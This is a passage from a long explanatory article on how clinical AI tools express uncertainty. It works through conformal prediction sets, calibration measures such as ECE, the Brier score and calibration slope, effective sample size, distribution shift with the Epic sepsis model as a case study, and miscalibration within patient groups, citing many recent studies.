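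The average list therefore has at least 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 diagnoses, the same average as for the tool that printed random numbers. The result is even worse for a numerical prediction such as blood pressure, where the range has to be infinitely wide on average. The proof doesn't apply if exact types of patient recur. For example, a model that used only sex and ten-year age bands would be given patients of the same type repeatedly, and could learn about that type directly.

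Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee might work. Suppose a hospital wants 95% coverage in every conceivable group that makes up at least a tenth of its patients. One crude method is to demand 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in a single group of that size, they would amount to 0.5% of all patients and so 5% of the group. Barber and colleagues proved that, for numerical ranges, any method that meets the hospital's goal must give ranges about as wide as those needed for 99.5% coverage overall.

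There are two ways around the result. One is to assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, in which case coverage for each kind of patient can approach the target as the data grow. Most doctors would probably accept that assumption, but the guarantee then depends on it. The other is to name the groups in advance, for example men under 25 and men from 25 to 35, and give each its own threshold. This needs no new assumption, only enough held-back patients in every group. A hospital could then promise 90% coverage for men over 65 as a group, but not for the individual man. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) mentions an extension to overlapping groups, which matters because the man belongs to "men", "over 65" and "short of breath" all at once. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reviews several such relaxed guarantees.

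### Tests on cervical cells and white blood cells

*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) compared prediction sets with the opinions of several experts. The researchers used Pap smears from 294 women at a hospital in rural Kenya and trained three networks to classify small images of cells as normal, low-grade lesion, high-grade lesion or artefact. For the test, four experts each labelled the same 438 images.

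At a 95% target, the sets contained the experts' majority label for 89% to 98% of the images, depending on the network and the version of conformal prediction. But on average, 18% to 37% of the labels in a set were ones that none of the four experts had chosen. The set matched the experts' list of labels exactly for only about a third of the images. Hagos and colleagues warn that a user who finds the right class in a set may assume that the other classes in it are meaningful too.

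An exact match is a strict test, because the experts themselves often disagreed (their agreement score was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and conformal prediction guarantees only that the majority label is in the set. The size of the sets was more informative than their contents, and it equalled the number of different labels the experts gave in 58% to 93% of images.

The simple misfit from the worked example also fell short of all four coverage targets with all three networks. At the 80% target, it covered only 68% to 71%. Hagos and colleagues do not explain this, but the test images may not have been exchangeable with the held-back ones. The test images came from 25 separate slides that four experts had finished labelling, and 9% showed high-grade lesions, compared with 4% of the held-back images. The other two versions, adaptive prediction sets and a refinement of them, met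 the target in 23 of 24 tests, though with longer lists.

Hagos and colleagues also gave the networks bone-marrow images, which belong to none of the four categories. Longer lists would have warned users that something was wrong, but the lists grew for only one of the three networks. The held-back cases can't help here because they contain nothing that resembles bone marrow.

The model in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) was far more accurate, sorting images of single blood cells into nine types correctly about 99% of the time. At targets of 95%, 90% and 80%, coverage was 94.2%, 89.7% and 79.7%. With 1,282 held-back images and 3,205 test images, shortfalls this small could easily be due to chance.

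Mehmood and colleagues argue that the images were exchangeable because the model had never trained on the held-back ones. That is necessary but not sufficient, because the held-back images came from only about six patients and the test images came from 16 others. Cells from one patient's blood share a disease and a stain, so even a large number of images from six patients is a weak basis for a guarantee about the next patient.

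None of the sets contained more than one cell type, and the model's best answer was almost always right, yet at the 95% target the sets left out the correct cell type for 5.8% of images. Most of those sets must have been empty. At the 80% target, about a fifth of the images would have had no answer. This happens when a model is more accurate than the target, because the misfit scores are so small that the cutoff becomes very strict and excludes some correct answers. A laboratory that wanted the right answer as often as possible would have done better to use the model's first choice instead of the sets.

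Mehmood and colleagues then took 2,000 images from another collection, using half to set new thresholds and the other half for testing. At the 95% target there were 54 empty sets, 882 with one cell type and 64 with more, and coverage was 94.6%. Some caution is warranted because these counts imply that every non-empty set contained the right cell type, as do the counts at the other two targets. That would be remarkable for a model that was wrong about 6% of the images in this collection.

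### Reading a short, a long or an empty list

A list with one diagnosis means that only one met the threshold for inclusion. That diagnosis can be less than 90% likely to be right, even though the label "90% coverage" makes it look 90% certain. Suppose a tool decides only between "effusion" and "no effusion", and 40 of 100 patients get a list with both answers. Those 40 lists cannot be wrong, so all ten of the misses that 90% coverage permits can fall among the 60 patients with a single answer. Only 50 of those 60 answers, or 83%, would then be right.

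A longer list means that the model's probabilities did not separate the candidates well enough for the chosen target. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* (Yaseen, Hippe and colleagues, 2026) uses models that predict whether a patient with advanced lung cancer will respond to treatment. It treats a list with both "responder" and "non-responder" as a reason for the doctor to gather more evidence before deciding. Coverage was 78% and 82% against a target of 80%, but with 27 patients, one patient changes it by almost four points.

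The length of a list also depends on the target. Yaseen and colleagues chose 80% because a target of 90% or 95% would have put both answers on the list for many more patients. A physician comparing two tools can't conclude that the one with shorter lists is better unless both use the same target.

The list also leaves out how likely each diagnosis is. The man's set includes both effusion and oedema, although the model gave effusion more than twice the probability of oedema. A physician might give them equal weight, or might think pneumonia has been ruled out because it isn't listed, when the model gave it a 10% probability. Before ruling out pneumonia for that reason, she would want to know how often the lists include it for patients who have it, and only the separate threshold for each diagnosis controls that.

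An empty list means that no diagnosis reached the bar. This cannot happen in the worked example, because at least one of the four diagnoses must have 25% or more and the bar is 15%. If the tool were more accurate and the bar were 95%, a patient with 80% for effusion and 20% for oedema would get an empty list. X-ray software normally leaves the image unmarked when it finds no disease, so a physician could easily mistake an empty list for a clean result. In fact, an empty list is the only kind that is certain to be wrong, because the patient must have one of the four diagnoses.

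Developers handle empty lists in different ways. Mehmood and colleagues would send cases with an empty list or several answers to a pathologist. Yaseen and colleagues replace the empty list with both answers, so the doctor sees an ambiguous case. The adaptive method in Angelopoulos and Bates always lists at least one diagnosis, so a physician would see only "effusion" for a patient whose list was empty in another tool.

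## Checking a score against what happened to patients

The 90% on the physician's screen comes with no guarantee that it is accurate, unlike a prediction set, which is constructed to have a given coverage. Checking it requires collecting the tool's past scores and comparing them with what later tests found.

### The reliability table

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients whose X-rays the tool flagged for effusion and who then had a CT scan. For simplicity, assume the tool gives only three different scores. A statistician groups the flags by score and counts how many in each group the CT scans confirmed.

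| Printed score | Flags | Confirmed by CT | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 85 | 85% | 10 points |
| 75% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 0 points |

This is a reliability table. A reliability diagram plots the same numbers, with the score on the horizontal axis and the share of correct predictions on the vertical axis. A calibrated tool's points lie on the diagonal. The tool in this example is calibrated at 55% and overconfident at the two higher scores.

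The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gaps, regardless of direction, with each row weighted by its number of cases.

ECE = (100/200 × 10) + (60/200 × 5) + (40/200 × 0) = 6.5 points

Papers usually write this as 0.065. Real tools give many different scores, so researchers sort them into bins and compare the average score in each bin with the share of predictions that were right. The method varies between papers. *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models*, a study of breast cancer detection, uses ten bins of equal width and compares the predicted probability of cancer with the share of cases that were cancer. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, use 15 bins with equal numbers of cases and compare the model's score for its preferred answer with how often that answer was right. A 20% probability of cancer stays at 20%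 in the first method but becomes an 80% score for "benign" in the second. ECEs from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

There is no agreed pass mark either. Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, wants vendors to give health systems a reliability diagram and an ECE as part of a minimum evidence package, but notes that many such measures have no accepted threshold. *MultiCaRe-Thorax*, which tests chest X-ray models, calls an ECE below 10 points reasonable calibration. The tool in the example would meet that standard, although its flags at 95% are wrong three times as often as the score implies.

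### How many cases a check needs

Some gaps come from chance. If a tool's score of 90% is exactly right and the hospital checks 100 such cases, the standard error of the observed share is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points

If the score is perfectly calibrated, about 95% of such checks will fall within two standard errors of the expected count, which here means 84 to 96 correct flags. A hospital that counted 86 would have little reason to call the tool overconfident. With 1,000 cases, the margin shrinks from about 6 percentage points to about 2.

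In the table of 200 flags, chance accounts for about 4 points either way in the top row, so the gap of 10 is almost certainly real. In the middle row it accounts for about 11 points, so the gap of 5 is weak evidence of a real difference. The perfect agreement in the bottom row is even weaker evidence that the score is accurate there, because with 40 cases the margin is about 15 points.

Chance also inflates the ECE. The calculation ignores the direction of each gap, so chance gaps add up instead of cancelling out. A perfectly calibrated tool would have an average ECE of about 3.5 points in a check of this size, so a tool with an ECE of 3 or 4 points in a small study may be well calibrated.

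Checking a score takes more patients when the outcome is rare, because most patients contribute little information about the high scores. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* concerns Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that can damage the heart's arteries. The researchers calculated beforehand that they needed at least 330 children, 33 of them with enlarged arteries, to check their model at a second hospital. They had 443 children, 43 of them with enlarged arteries, and found that the model overestimated the risk. *Importance of sample size on the quality and utility* (2025) points to existing software for this kind of calculation.

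### The Brier score and the calibration slope

The ECE measures only calibration. The Brier score, the average squared difference between score and outcome, also reflects discrimination.

A flag at 95% adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the total if it is right, and 0.95², or 0.9025, if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average over all 200 flags, which is 0.182. Correcting the three scores to 85%, 70% and 55% would remove the calibration error but lower the Brier score only to 0.176. The remaining 0.176 comes from the overlap in scores between real effusions and false alarms, which no correction of the scores can reduce.

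A second tool gives all 200 flags the same score of 74.5%, the overall share that CT confirmed. Its ECE of zero is better than the first tool's, but its Brier score of 0.190 is worse. Van Calster and colleagues call a measure "proper" if, on average, no incorrect probabilities can score better than the correct ones. The Brier score also meets the stricter condition that only the correct probabilities get the best expected score.

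A drawback of the Brier score is that it depends on how common the condition is. If 3% of patients have a disease, a tool that gives everyone a 3% risk scores 0.029, which looks excellent. The score can also improve while calibration gets worse. *Machine learning-based prediction of prolonged length of stay in older patients* reports a Brier score of 0.161 in patients from the period and place in which the researchers built the model, and 0.147 in outside patients. Yet the model's predicted risks matched outcomes well in the first group and were clearly too high in the second.

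The calibration slope shows whether scores are too extreme. To calculate it, the statistician turns every score into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and fits a line:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the score

Here b is the slope and a is the intercept, the two constants of Platt scaling, used to describe the error instead of correcting it. A slope of 1 is ideal. If the slope is below 1, high scores are too high and low scores are too low. If it is above 1, the scores are too cautious. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, a printed 90% should be 75%, an error that a temperature of 2 would correct. The slope for the 200 flags is about 0.54.

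A tool can have a slope of 1 and still overestimate every patient's risk, because a uniform shift changes only the intercept. In outside patients, the length-of-stay model had a reasonable slope of 0.89 but an intercept of −0.48. When the model predicted a 50% risk of a long stay, the actual risk was about 38%.

The slope can also reveal a problem in a model with a good Brier score. *Interpretable machine learning model based on routine metabolic laboratory indices*, on advanced kidney disease, reports a Brier score of 0.028 in outside patients but a slope of 0.71. *Development and Validation of a Multivariable Prediction Model for Recurrent Osteoporotic Fractures*, on older people with diabetes, reports a worse slope of 0.46 among 140 outside patients. Even with so few patients, the 95% confidence interval of 0.31 to 0.62 is well below 1.

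### Good results that mislead

Real models can become more like the hypothetical tool that gives everyone the average. In *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026) trained three models on 3,662 photographs from a hospital in India to detect diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) serious enough to need a specialist. They then tested the models on 1,744 photographs from France. RETFound, a model pretrained on 1.6 million retinal images, had the lowest ECE on the French photographs, at 8.6 points. MedSigLIP, a general medical model, had an ECE of 10.9 points.

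RETFound predicted less well than MedSigLIP, with an AUROC of 0.70 compared with 0.92, but a buyer who compared only the ECEs would choose it. Poyrazer and colleagues explain that RETFound's probabilities had bunched together near the point where the model switches from one answer to the other, which keeps the ECE low without making the predictions better. The Brier scores were 0.185 for RETFound and 0.127 for MedSigLIP. Since 26% of the French photographs showed serious disease, giving every photograph a 26% probability would have scored 0.193, so RETFound was barely better than no model.

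An average over all scores can also hide overconfidence among the highest ones. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions. It gives 900 of them a score of 60%, and 60% of those are right. It gives the other 100 a score of 99%, but only 80 are right. The ECE is 1.9 points, one of the best figures in this literature. A physician who skips further checks only when the score is very high would be relying on those 100 predictions, expecting 1 to be wrong when 20 are.

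Looking at the rows separately solves this problem. Some papers also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin (19 points in this example), although a bin with few cases can have a large gap by chance. *MLHNet-Lung*, about a model that classifies CT images of the lung, gives enough detail to check the highest scores. The ECE was 4.1 points and the largest gap was 9.2. In the bin from 80% to 100%, which held most of the images, the average score was 96.4% and 97.3% of the answers were right, so the scores were, if anything, slightly too low where users would rely on them most. Six wrong answers still had scores above 70%.

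Errors at the low end of the scale also matter if they can change a decision. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, describes a hypothetical model with an excellent AUROC of 0.90 that overestimates every low risk by ten percentage points. A patient whose true risk is 0.1% gets a prediction of 10.1%, and if doctors treat everyone above 10%, he is treated unnecessarily.

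Poorly chosen test cases can make a model's confidence scores look more accurate without making the model more useful for new patients. A brain scan consists of many slices, and if a researcher splits the slices at random, some patients end up in both the training and the test data. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) measured the effect on four models. ResNet50 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.2 points when patients were kept apart and 0.3 points when slices were split at random. The other three models also had a lower ECE with the random split.

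Checking a model on the same patients used to build it is even worse. Ordinary logistic regression always has a calibration slope of 1 on its own training data, so that slope is not evidence that the model will be well calibrated for new patients. *Development and internal validation of a risk prediction model*, a study of arm swelling after breast cancer surgery, reports a slope of 1.000 on its training data. When the researchers used repeated resampling to correct for overfitting, the slope fell to 0.711.

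### How overconfident medical models are

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, is the standard reference for overconfidence. According to Hekler and colleagues, it found that the image networks of the time, such as ResNet and DenseNet, assigned too much confidence to their wrong answers, and many later studies had similar results. Researchers still often cite this finding as a general fact about neural networks.

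Hekler and colleagues found that three newer neural network designs were underconfident rather than overconfident when tested on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, but its scores were too low, giving it an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 points. An older design, the Vision Transformer, was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated (3.8 points). Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6 points for ConvNeXt and 2.1 for the Vision Transformer, so the underconfidence was easy to correct.

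Hekler and colleagues then adapted four designs, two older and two newer, to four collections of medical images, ranging from 780 breast ultrasound images to 109,309 retinal scans. The type of design mattered more than its age here. Convolutional networks, which analyze an image starting from small local patterns, were better calibrated than transformers on all four collections. Temperature scaling worked about as well on photographs of skin lesions as it had on everyday photographs, but helped less on the ultrasound images, retinal scans and chest X-rays. A vendor therefore can't assume that good or bad calibration on everyday photographs will carry over to medical images.

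The way developers adapt a model can matter even more. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) ran 1,638 experiments on models trained with pairs of images and text. In one set, they adapted a single model to grade diabetic retinopathy using six methods, each of which adjusts only a small part of the model. Three of the methods gave an average ECE between about 3.5 and 4.8 points. Another gave 11.5, although its accuracy was about 72%, and the worst gave 23 points with an accuracy of about 66%. They also found underconfidence, which they trace to cases where the model's raw number for the right answer was only slightly higher than those for the other answers. The ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so these figures alone don't show how much of the error was overconfidence.

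Poyrazer and colleagues found that all three models' scores were too high on the French photographs, exceeding the share of correct predictions by roughly 5 to 15 points in most bins. Two other 2026 studies also tested their models on both familiar and outside patients. *AI-Assisted Multilabel Diagnosis of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms* tests a model that reads heart tracings, and *MRI-derived deep-feature model for differentiating stage I endometrial carcinoma* tests four models that distinguish early cancer of the womb lining from a precancerous condition. Including the length-of-stay study, there are four studies to compare.

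| Study | Measure | Test cases from the same source as the training data | Outside patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poyrazer and colleagues, three models | ECE | 1.4 to 2.2 points | 8.6 to 14.9 points |
| *AI-Assisted Multilabel Diagnosis of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms* | ECE | 12.4 points | 21.0 points |
| *MRI-derived deep-feature model for differentiating stage I endometrial carcinoma*, four models | Slope | 0.67 to 0.91 | 0.13 to 0.84 |
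| *Machine learning-based prediction of prolonged length of stay in older patients* | Slope | 1.01 | 0.89 |

All four models did worse on outside patients, and calibration slopes below 1 mean that the scores had become too extreme. The lowest slope was 0.13, for a womb-cancer model. If that model's intercept were 0, a score of 90% would correspond to an actual probability of 57%. In outside patients, the four womb-cancer models had Brier scores from 0.20 to 0.34, where lower is better. Assigning every patient a 50% probability would have scored 0.25.

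Readers can't take a typical figure from this table, because models differ widely and the studies that check calibration may not resemble the ones that don't. The systematic review found that researchers had assessed calibration for only about a third of the models hospitals had put into use. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in work on leukaemia, where studies mostly report accuracy and AUROC and routinely leave out calibration. So for most tools a non-expert will meet, nobody has published a measure of how overconfident the tool is.

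### What a checked score says about one patient

Two tools can give the same person different risk estimates even when each tool's scores match outcomes in every row.

Suppose 10 of 100 heart attack patients die. Half the patients are old, and 8 of those 50 die, compared with 2 of the 50 younger ones. Half have low blood pressure, and 8 of those 50 die, compared with 2 of the 50 with normal blood pressure. For an old man with normal blood pressure, a model that uses only age predicts a 16% risk of death, while one that uses only blood pressure predicts 4%. Both models are perfectly calibrated, because each predicted risk matches the death rate among the patients who receive it, so a reliability table can't show which number he should believe.

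Models can give the same patient different risks even when they use the same information. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, built five kinds of model to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. They trained all five on the same 23,034 American patients, using the same 15 facts about each, such as age, pulse and blood pressure. They then tested the models on 17,796 patients from other countries. Every model had an AUROC of 0.82 or 0.83 and a calibration slope between 0.96 and 1.04. The models were interchangeable by these usual standards, but their predicted risks for individual patients differed substantially.

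Part of the reason is that a model depends on which patients happened to be in the training data. Riley, Pate and colleagues point out in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* that another sample of the same size from the same population could have led to a very different model. The same patient might then have received a different risk estimate.

Effective sample size puts this uncertainty into a number that a patient might understand. *Effective sample size* (2023) introduced it for logistic regression and related models as something close to a "number of patients like you". The formula is

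N* = p(1 − p) / V

where p is the patient's predicted risk and V is the variance of that prediction across models built from different samples. If the risk is 10%, p(1 − p) is 0.09. If the predictions for this patient typically vary by 3 points from one sample to another, V is 0.03², or 0.0009, and N* is 100. The 10% is then as uncertain as a percentage counted among 100 similar patients, which, as with the 100 flags at 90%, means about 6 points either way. If the predictions typically vary by 15 points, N* is only 4.

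Nobody can collect hundreds of new samples of 23,034 patients, so Thomassen and colleagues simulated them:

1. They fitted the model and noted the risk it gave each patient.
2. They drew a made-up outcome for every patient from that risk, so that a patient with a 10% risk "died" in about one simulation out of ten.
3. They fitted the same kind of model again to the made-up outcomes.
4. They did this 200 times and measured how much each patient's predicted risk varied.

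| Model | Median effective sample size | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net (logistic regression that keeps its weights small) | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees, each correcting the ones before) | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest (an average of many separate decision trees) | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

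The random forest was trained on 23,034 people, but its prediction for the typical patient was about as uncertain as a percentage based on four people. Even with logistic regression, at least one patient's predicted risk was as uncertain as a percentage based on 12 people.

The figure of 4 needs some care. Thomassen and colleagues ran the random forest with default settings but tuned the elastic net, XGBoost and the neural network. They also calculated effective sample sizes for the same patients they used to train the models. A random forest follows its training cases closely, so the patient's own simulated outcome probably affected each refitted forest's prediction. The number might well be higher for a new patient. The forest's good slope in patients from other countries also suggests this, because predictions this unstable would normally be too extreme.

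High values of N* also need careful interpretation, because the calculation assumes that the model is correct. Logistic regression applies the same few weights to everyone, so thousands of patients contribute to the estimate of each weight, and the predictions barely change from sample to sample. If the weights are wrong for some kind of patient, the predictions for those patients will be stable but wrong. The highest value in the table is almost three times the number of patients in the study, so N* is not a literal count of patients. Values that high occurred only for patients with extremely low risks. N* also excludes the disagreement between different kinds of model, which was large in this study.

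Only the developer can run the simulation, because it needs the training data. Thomassen and colleagues suggest that developers save a compact copy of each of the 200 refitted models and supply the copies with the main model, so that a hospital could calculate N* for every new patient. The doctor could then say how many people of similar age and health the prediction is effectively based on. Thomassen and colleagues haven't tested whether that helps anyone decide, and they expect some patients would ask whether any of those people were women. None of the five heart attack models had sex among its predictors, so even an N* in the thousands wouldn't show whether any were.

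## Whether a score still holds in another hospital and for every group of patients

A reliability table describes only the patients whose scores and outcomes went into it. Another hospital's patients may be older or less ill, or their X-rays may come from a different machine. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to build or check a model and the cases it is now used on. It can make a calibrated score wrong even though the software has not changed.

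### How the cases can change

In a prevalence shift, the disease becomes more or less common among the patients being tested. For example, if developers checked an X-ray tool only on patients who also needed a CT scan, a smaller share of X-rays will show effusions when a hospital runs the tool on everyone with a cough.

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the same input still carries the same risk. *Safe AI for health and beyond* (Abroshan, Burkhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of breast tumours, which may be smaller at diagnosis than they were decades ago because more women attend screening. A small tumour may carry the same risk now as it did then, but a model trained on few small tumours has little basis for its confidence score on one.

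In a concept shift, the same input leads to a different outcome. Cancer treatment has improved, so a woman diagnosed today may live longer than a woman with the same tumour in 1985. Abroshan and colleagues expect that a model built on old records might underestimate a current patient's chance of survival.

Hospitals can also define the same disease differently. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied several standard definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to the same 198,494 hospital visits. One definition gave 5,832 cases and another gave 2,366. A score calibrated for the first definition would be far too high for the second.

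Most moves to a new hospital probably involve several of these changes at once, but tests of new methods often cover only one. For example, IF-COMP did well on damaged photographs that showed the same ten categories in the same proportions as the clean ones.

### A score of 80% where the disease is rarer

The effect of a prevalence shift is easy to calculate. Suppose a score of 80% is exactly right at a hospital where 20% of patients have the disease. If 100 of every 1,000 patients get this score, 80 of them have the disease. Those 80 are 40% of the 200 patients with the disease, and the other 20 are 2.5% of the 800 without it.

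At a second hospital, only 5% of patients have the disease. If the disease looks the same in both places, the tool still gives a score of 80% to 40% of patients with the disease and 2.5% of those without it. Among 1,000 patients, 20 of the 50 with the disease and about 24 of the 950 without it would get that score. Only 46% of the patients with that score (20 of about 44) therefore have the disease, rather than 80%.

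The same result comes from a formula that uses odds, p / (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (odds of the disease here / odds of the disease there)

The corrected odds here are 4 × (0.053 / 0.25), or 0.84, which is a probability of 46%. By the same formula, a score of 20% should be 5%. The AUROC doesn't change, so a buyer who looked only at discrimination would miss the error. A statistician who knows how common the disease is in both places can correct every score without any labelled local cases.

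The correction works only if the disease looks the same in both hospitals. If patients come to the second hospital earlier, with smaller effusions, the tool will give a high score to fewer than 40% of them, and the formula will give the wrong result.

Models make the opposite error, underestimating risk, when a disease is more common than it was in the patients used to develop them. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a model for primary care that researchers also tested on 440 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital, 163 of whom had sepsis. The AUROC was good, at 0.80 for a simplified version and 0.84 for the full one. But 1.4 and 1.5 times as many patients had sepsis as the two versions predicted (about 110 to 115 cases). The hospital's higher rate of sepsis is a likely cause, but its use of an older definition of sepsis may also have contributed.

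### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of a model failing at other hospitals is Epic Systems' sepsis model. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's record software, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes.

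Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's fact sheet (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*). The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and was poorly calibrated (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

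Epic disputed the findings. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers replied that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined the onset of sepsis differently, using billing codes. Part of the gap in accuracy may therefore come from the definition rather than the patients. That wouldn't have helped a doctor in Michigan, who needed to know about sepsis as doctors diagnose it.

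Another likely cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score partly reflected what the doctor suspected. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83 in tests of this first version at other hospitals.

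Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each health system can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. The new version had a higher AUROC than the old one at all four, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84.

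To compare the sites, the researchers found the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
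| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital can't copy another hospital's alarm threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The two had similar rates of sepsis, so prevalence doesn't explain the difference. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when patients arrive with it than when it begins on a ward. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% in Michigan.

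The table also shows that reading the score as a percentage would overstate a flagged patient's risk of sepsis. Every flagged patient at Emory had reached a score of at least 37, but only 25% of them had sepsis. At all four sites, the percentage of flagged patients with sepsis was lower than the score threshold for a flag. A single high reading is an even weaker sign that sepsis is imminent, since only 2% to 4% of the readings above these thresholds came within four hours before sepsis.

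These figures also leave out some difficult patients. Epic's developers advise against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients whose sepsis began in that hour and who had no blood count. In Michigan, that removed 30% of all sepsis cases.

Dutta and colleagues adjusted the second version on about 250,000 encounters at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals, then ran it for more than five months without showing anyone the scores. They note that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. When treated as percentages, the scores had a calibration error of 5 to 7 percentage points, depending on the definition of sepsis.

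That would look like reasonable calibration by the ten-point standard mentioned earlier, but only 1.2% to 2.9% of the patients had sepsis, so the average error was larger than the average risk.

As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which covers other Epic tools such as those that predict readmission and missed appointments, found lower and more variable AUROCs in outside tests than in Epic's own figures. An Epic spokesperson told the reporter Anuja Vaidya that most of the studies in the review tested first-generation models, and that Epic already advises customers to validate and adapt its tools locally.

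Most sepsis models have had much less scrutiny than Epic's. In the review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, fewer than half of the studies reported a test on outside patients.

### Detectors of unfamiliar patients

Outcomes take time to collect, so engineers also check the inputs for warning signs. Some detectors examine one case at a time and flag an X-ray that differs from the training images. Others compare a batch of recent patients with the patients in the training data.

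Abroshan and colleagues describe Learning Machines Drift, a free software package for the second job. One of its tests, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between two distributions. If 40% of the original patients were under 50 and only 25% of this month's patients are, the gap at that age is 15 percentage points. The package can also train a second model to tell old records from new ones. If that model does no better than guessing, it has detected no difference between the two sets.

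With enough data, these tests flag differences too small to matter. If each set has 100,000 patients, a gap of one percentage point is statistically significant under the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, even though a change that small may have no effect on the scores. The hospital must then decide which alarms to investigate.

The failures they miss are more serious. In the prevalence example, each X-ray at the second hospital looks ordinary, so a detector that examines single images has nothing to flag. Comparing batches would show that scores of 80% had become rarer, down from 100 to 44 per 1,000 patients. But the same drop could mean that the disease is rarer or that the tool has started to miss it, and the patients' diagnoses are needed to tell which.

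A detector that uses only a model's inputs and scores cannot detect a pure concept shift, in which the inputs stay the same but their relationship to the outcome changes. For example, if a new drug halves the death rate among patients who otherwise look the same, the records going into the model and the scores it produces do not change. Every score now overstates the risk of death, and the hospital can discover this only by counting deaths.

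Detectors can also fail on inputs that are obviously wrong, as two of the three networks in Hagos and colleagues' study did with images of bone marrow. Kelly therefore wants vendors to show that their measure of uncertainty rises on unfamiliar data, and hospitals to monitor how often a tool declines to answer. Both are worthwhile, but neither can replace checking the scores against outcomes.

### Right on average, wrong for a group

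Suppose a tool gives each of 1,000 patients a score of 80%, and 800 of them have the disease, so the score is accurate for the group as a whole. Of the 800 patients under 65, 680 (85%) have the disease, compared with 120 of the 200 older patients (60%). The tool is therefore overconfident by 20 percentage points for older patients, which the reliability table would show only if it had a separate row for them.

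Prediction sets can fail in the same way. Skin disease is a natural test because skin colour changes how a lesion looks. In *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) trained a network on a collection of 16,577 photographs to recognise 114 skin conditions. They compared coverage across six skin types, from the lightest (type 1) to the darkest (type 6).

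With a coverage target of 90%, the gap between skin types was small, at 2.6 percentage points. With a target of 50%, it was 5.9 points. Lu and colleagues describe these figures as averages over pairs of skin types, but their printed formula divides by the number of types instead of the number of pairs. If their calculation followed the formula, the average gaps were smaller than reported.

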